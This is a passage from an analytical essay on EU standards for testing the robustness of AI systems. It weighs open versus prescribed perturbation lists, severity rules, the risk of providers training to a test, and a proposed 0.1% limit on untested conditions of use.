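However, the comparison doesn't show that the two systems need different tests. Each team chose which risk to study, and that choice doesn't prove the other risk was irrelevant. The kidney classifier also has to work on samples from other hospitals, and its developers tested it on data from Aachen. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could manipulate X-rays as well as tissue images. A domain standard might reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems and let a provider omit one for a stated reason. The example then supports a common minimum for medical imaging at least as well as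 separate lists for each use.

### The case for open choices

ISO/IEC defend leaving the choice of perturbations open because relevance differs by use, but a standard could handle this by listing perturbations and allowing exceptions. The bottle-cap factory could write "indoor camera" beside snow to explain why it skipped that test, and an assessor could check the reason in seconds. Severity is harder to prescribe because a fixed noise level of σ = 20 would be too harsh for a good camera and too mild for a very poor one. This is a reason not to fix the values, but a standard could still prescribe how to measure severity.

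Providers can also train a system for a fixed test. An illustrative example in a non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), shows how this might happen. The system in the example detects false reports, and its worst error is to classify a true complaint as false. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports and randomly changes 5% of the words in each, using a general stock of Spanish words.

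If a standard made this test compulsory, a provider could train its system on reports altered by the same program. The system might learn to ignore words that obviously don't belong but not learn to handle misspellings, because the test doesn't include them. Its score could then drop by 1 point in the test but by 8 points on reports where people misspell words (invented figures).

A provider that designs its own test can train for it even more easily than for a prescribed one, so leaving the choice open doesn't prevent training to the test. A better remedy is to publish the perturbation family and range of severities but let the assessor pick the exact severities and random seeds, and to add some data from real use. A system that has learned to cope with everything in a realistic range has the robustness the test was meant to encourage. Training to the test is a problem when the artificial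 perturbations differ from real ones.

Lists also go out of date, as do references to them. In December 2025, AESIA described prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness, but eight months later that number covered transparency instead. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, so they want a repository that can be updated faster than a standard.

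A repository can't easily be both quick to update and binding. The Commission assesses a particular text before it gives a standard legal effect, so if the standards bodies could later change a binding list, they would be changing the conditions for the presumption of conformity without that assessment. They could keep the list informative, but then providers could ignore it.

Tests for natural disturbances go out of date more slowly than tests for attacks. Fog with 100 m visibility will remove as much contrast in 2036 as it does in 2026, so a standard can safely include it. New attack methods appear all the time, so a standard that named one would soon require testing against an outdated attack. A standard could instead specify the attacker's resources, such as one customer account for five days, and leave the current methods to the repository.

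### A minimum set with justified additions

A compromise would be to require a short list of perturbation families for each type of data, let providers omit a family for a stated reason, and require them to add conditions from their own risk analysis. IEEE 3129 already requires both corruptions and attacks for image recognition, but it leaves the severities to be agreed by the parties to the test. A required list also needs a rule for severities, because otherwise a provider could include every family at a severity too low to affect the system.

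One possible rule limits how much of a system's real use the test may leave out. Suppose conditions beyond the tested severities may make up at most 0.1% of use in total. The table applies this rule to the invented figures from the earlier examples.

| System | What the provider would like to leave out | Share of use | Result under a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sorter | The camera with noise of σ = 20 | 5% of photographs | Has to test it |
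| Sign reader | Fog with visibility below 100 m | 0.1% of driving time | May leave it out |
| Loan model | Monthly income in the annual field | 0.2% of applications | Has to test it |

The same rule applies to all three systems, although their perturbations have nothing in common. The word "together" is essential because without it a provider could divide dense fog into fog by day, at night and at dawn until each fell below 0.1%.

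A single limit would still be too lenient for some uses. A bank with 2 million applications a year could leave out conditions that affect 2,000 people. The standard would therefore need a lower limit where errors do more harm. With a limit of 0.01%, the sign reader would have to cope with visibility down to 50 m. Science alone can't determine these percentages, but a committee would choose them once, after a public enquiry, instead of each provider choosing them in its own files.

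The rule also requires data that small providers may not have. A standard could give them a harsh default severity for each family, which they could replace with a milder one once they had measured their conditions. This would reward measurement, whereas letting providers choose freely gives an easier test to those that never look for their worst camera. The default would have to be achievable, or small providers with good enough systems would fail for lack of data.

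The tests that providers must add themselves are the weak point of any minimum set. A provider that earns the presumption of conformity by passing the listed tests has little reason to look for other conditions that could make its system fail. The standard could require additions based on existing records, such as complaints and failure reports. If three hospitals have reported that a scanner's new software changes the contrast of its images, the provider would have to test that change even if the minimum set doesn't include it. A new product has no such records, so its provider would still have to think of the missing conditions itself.
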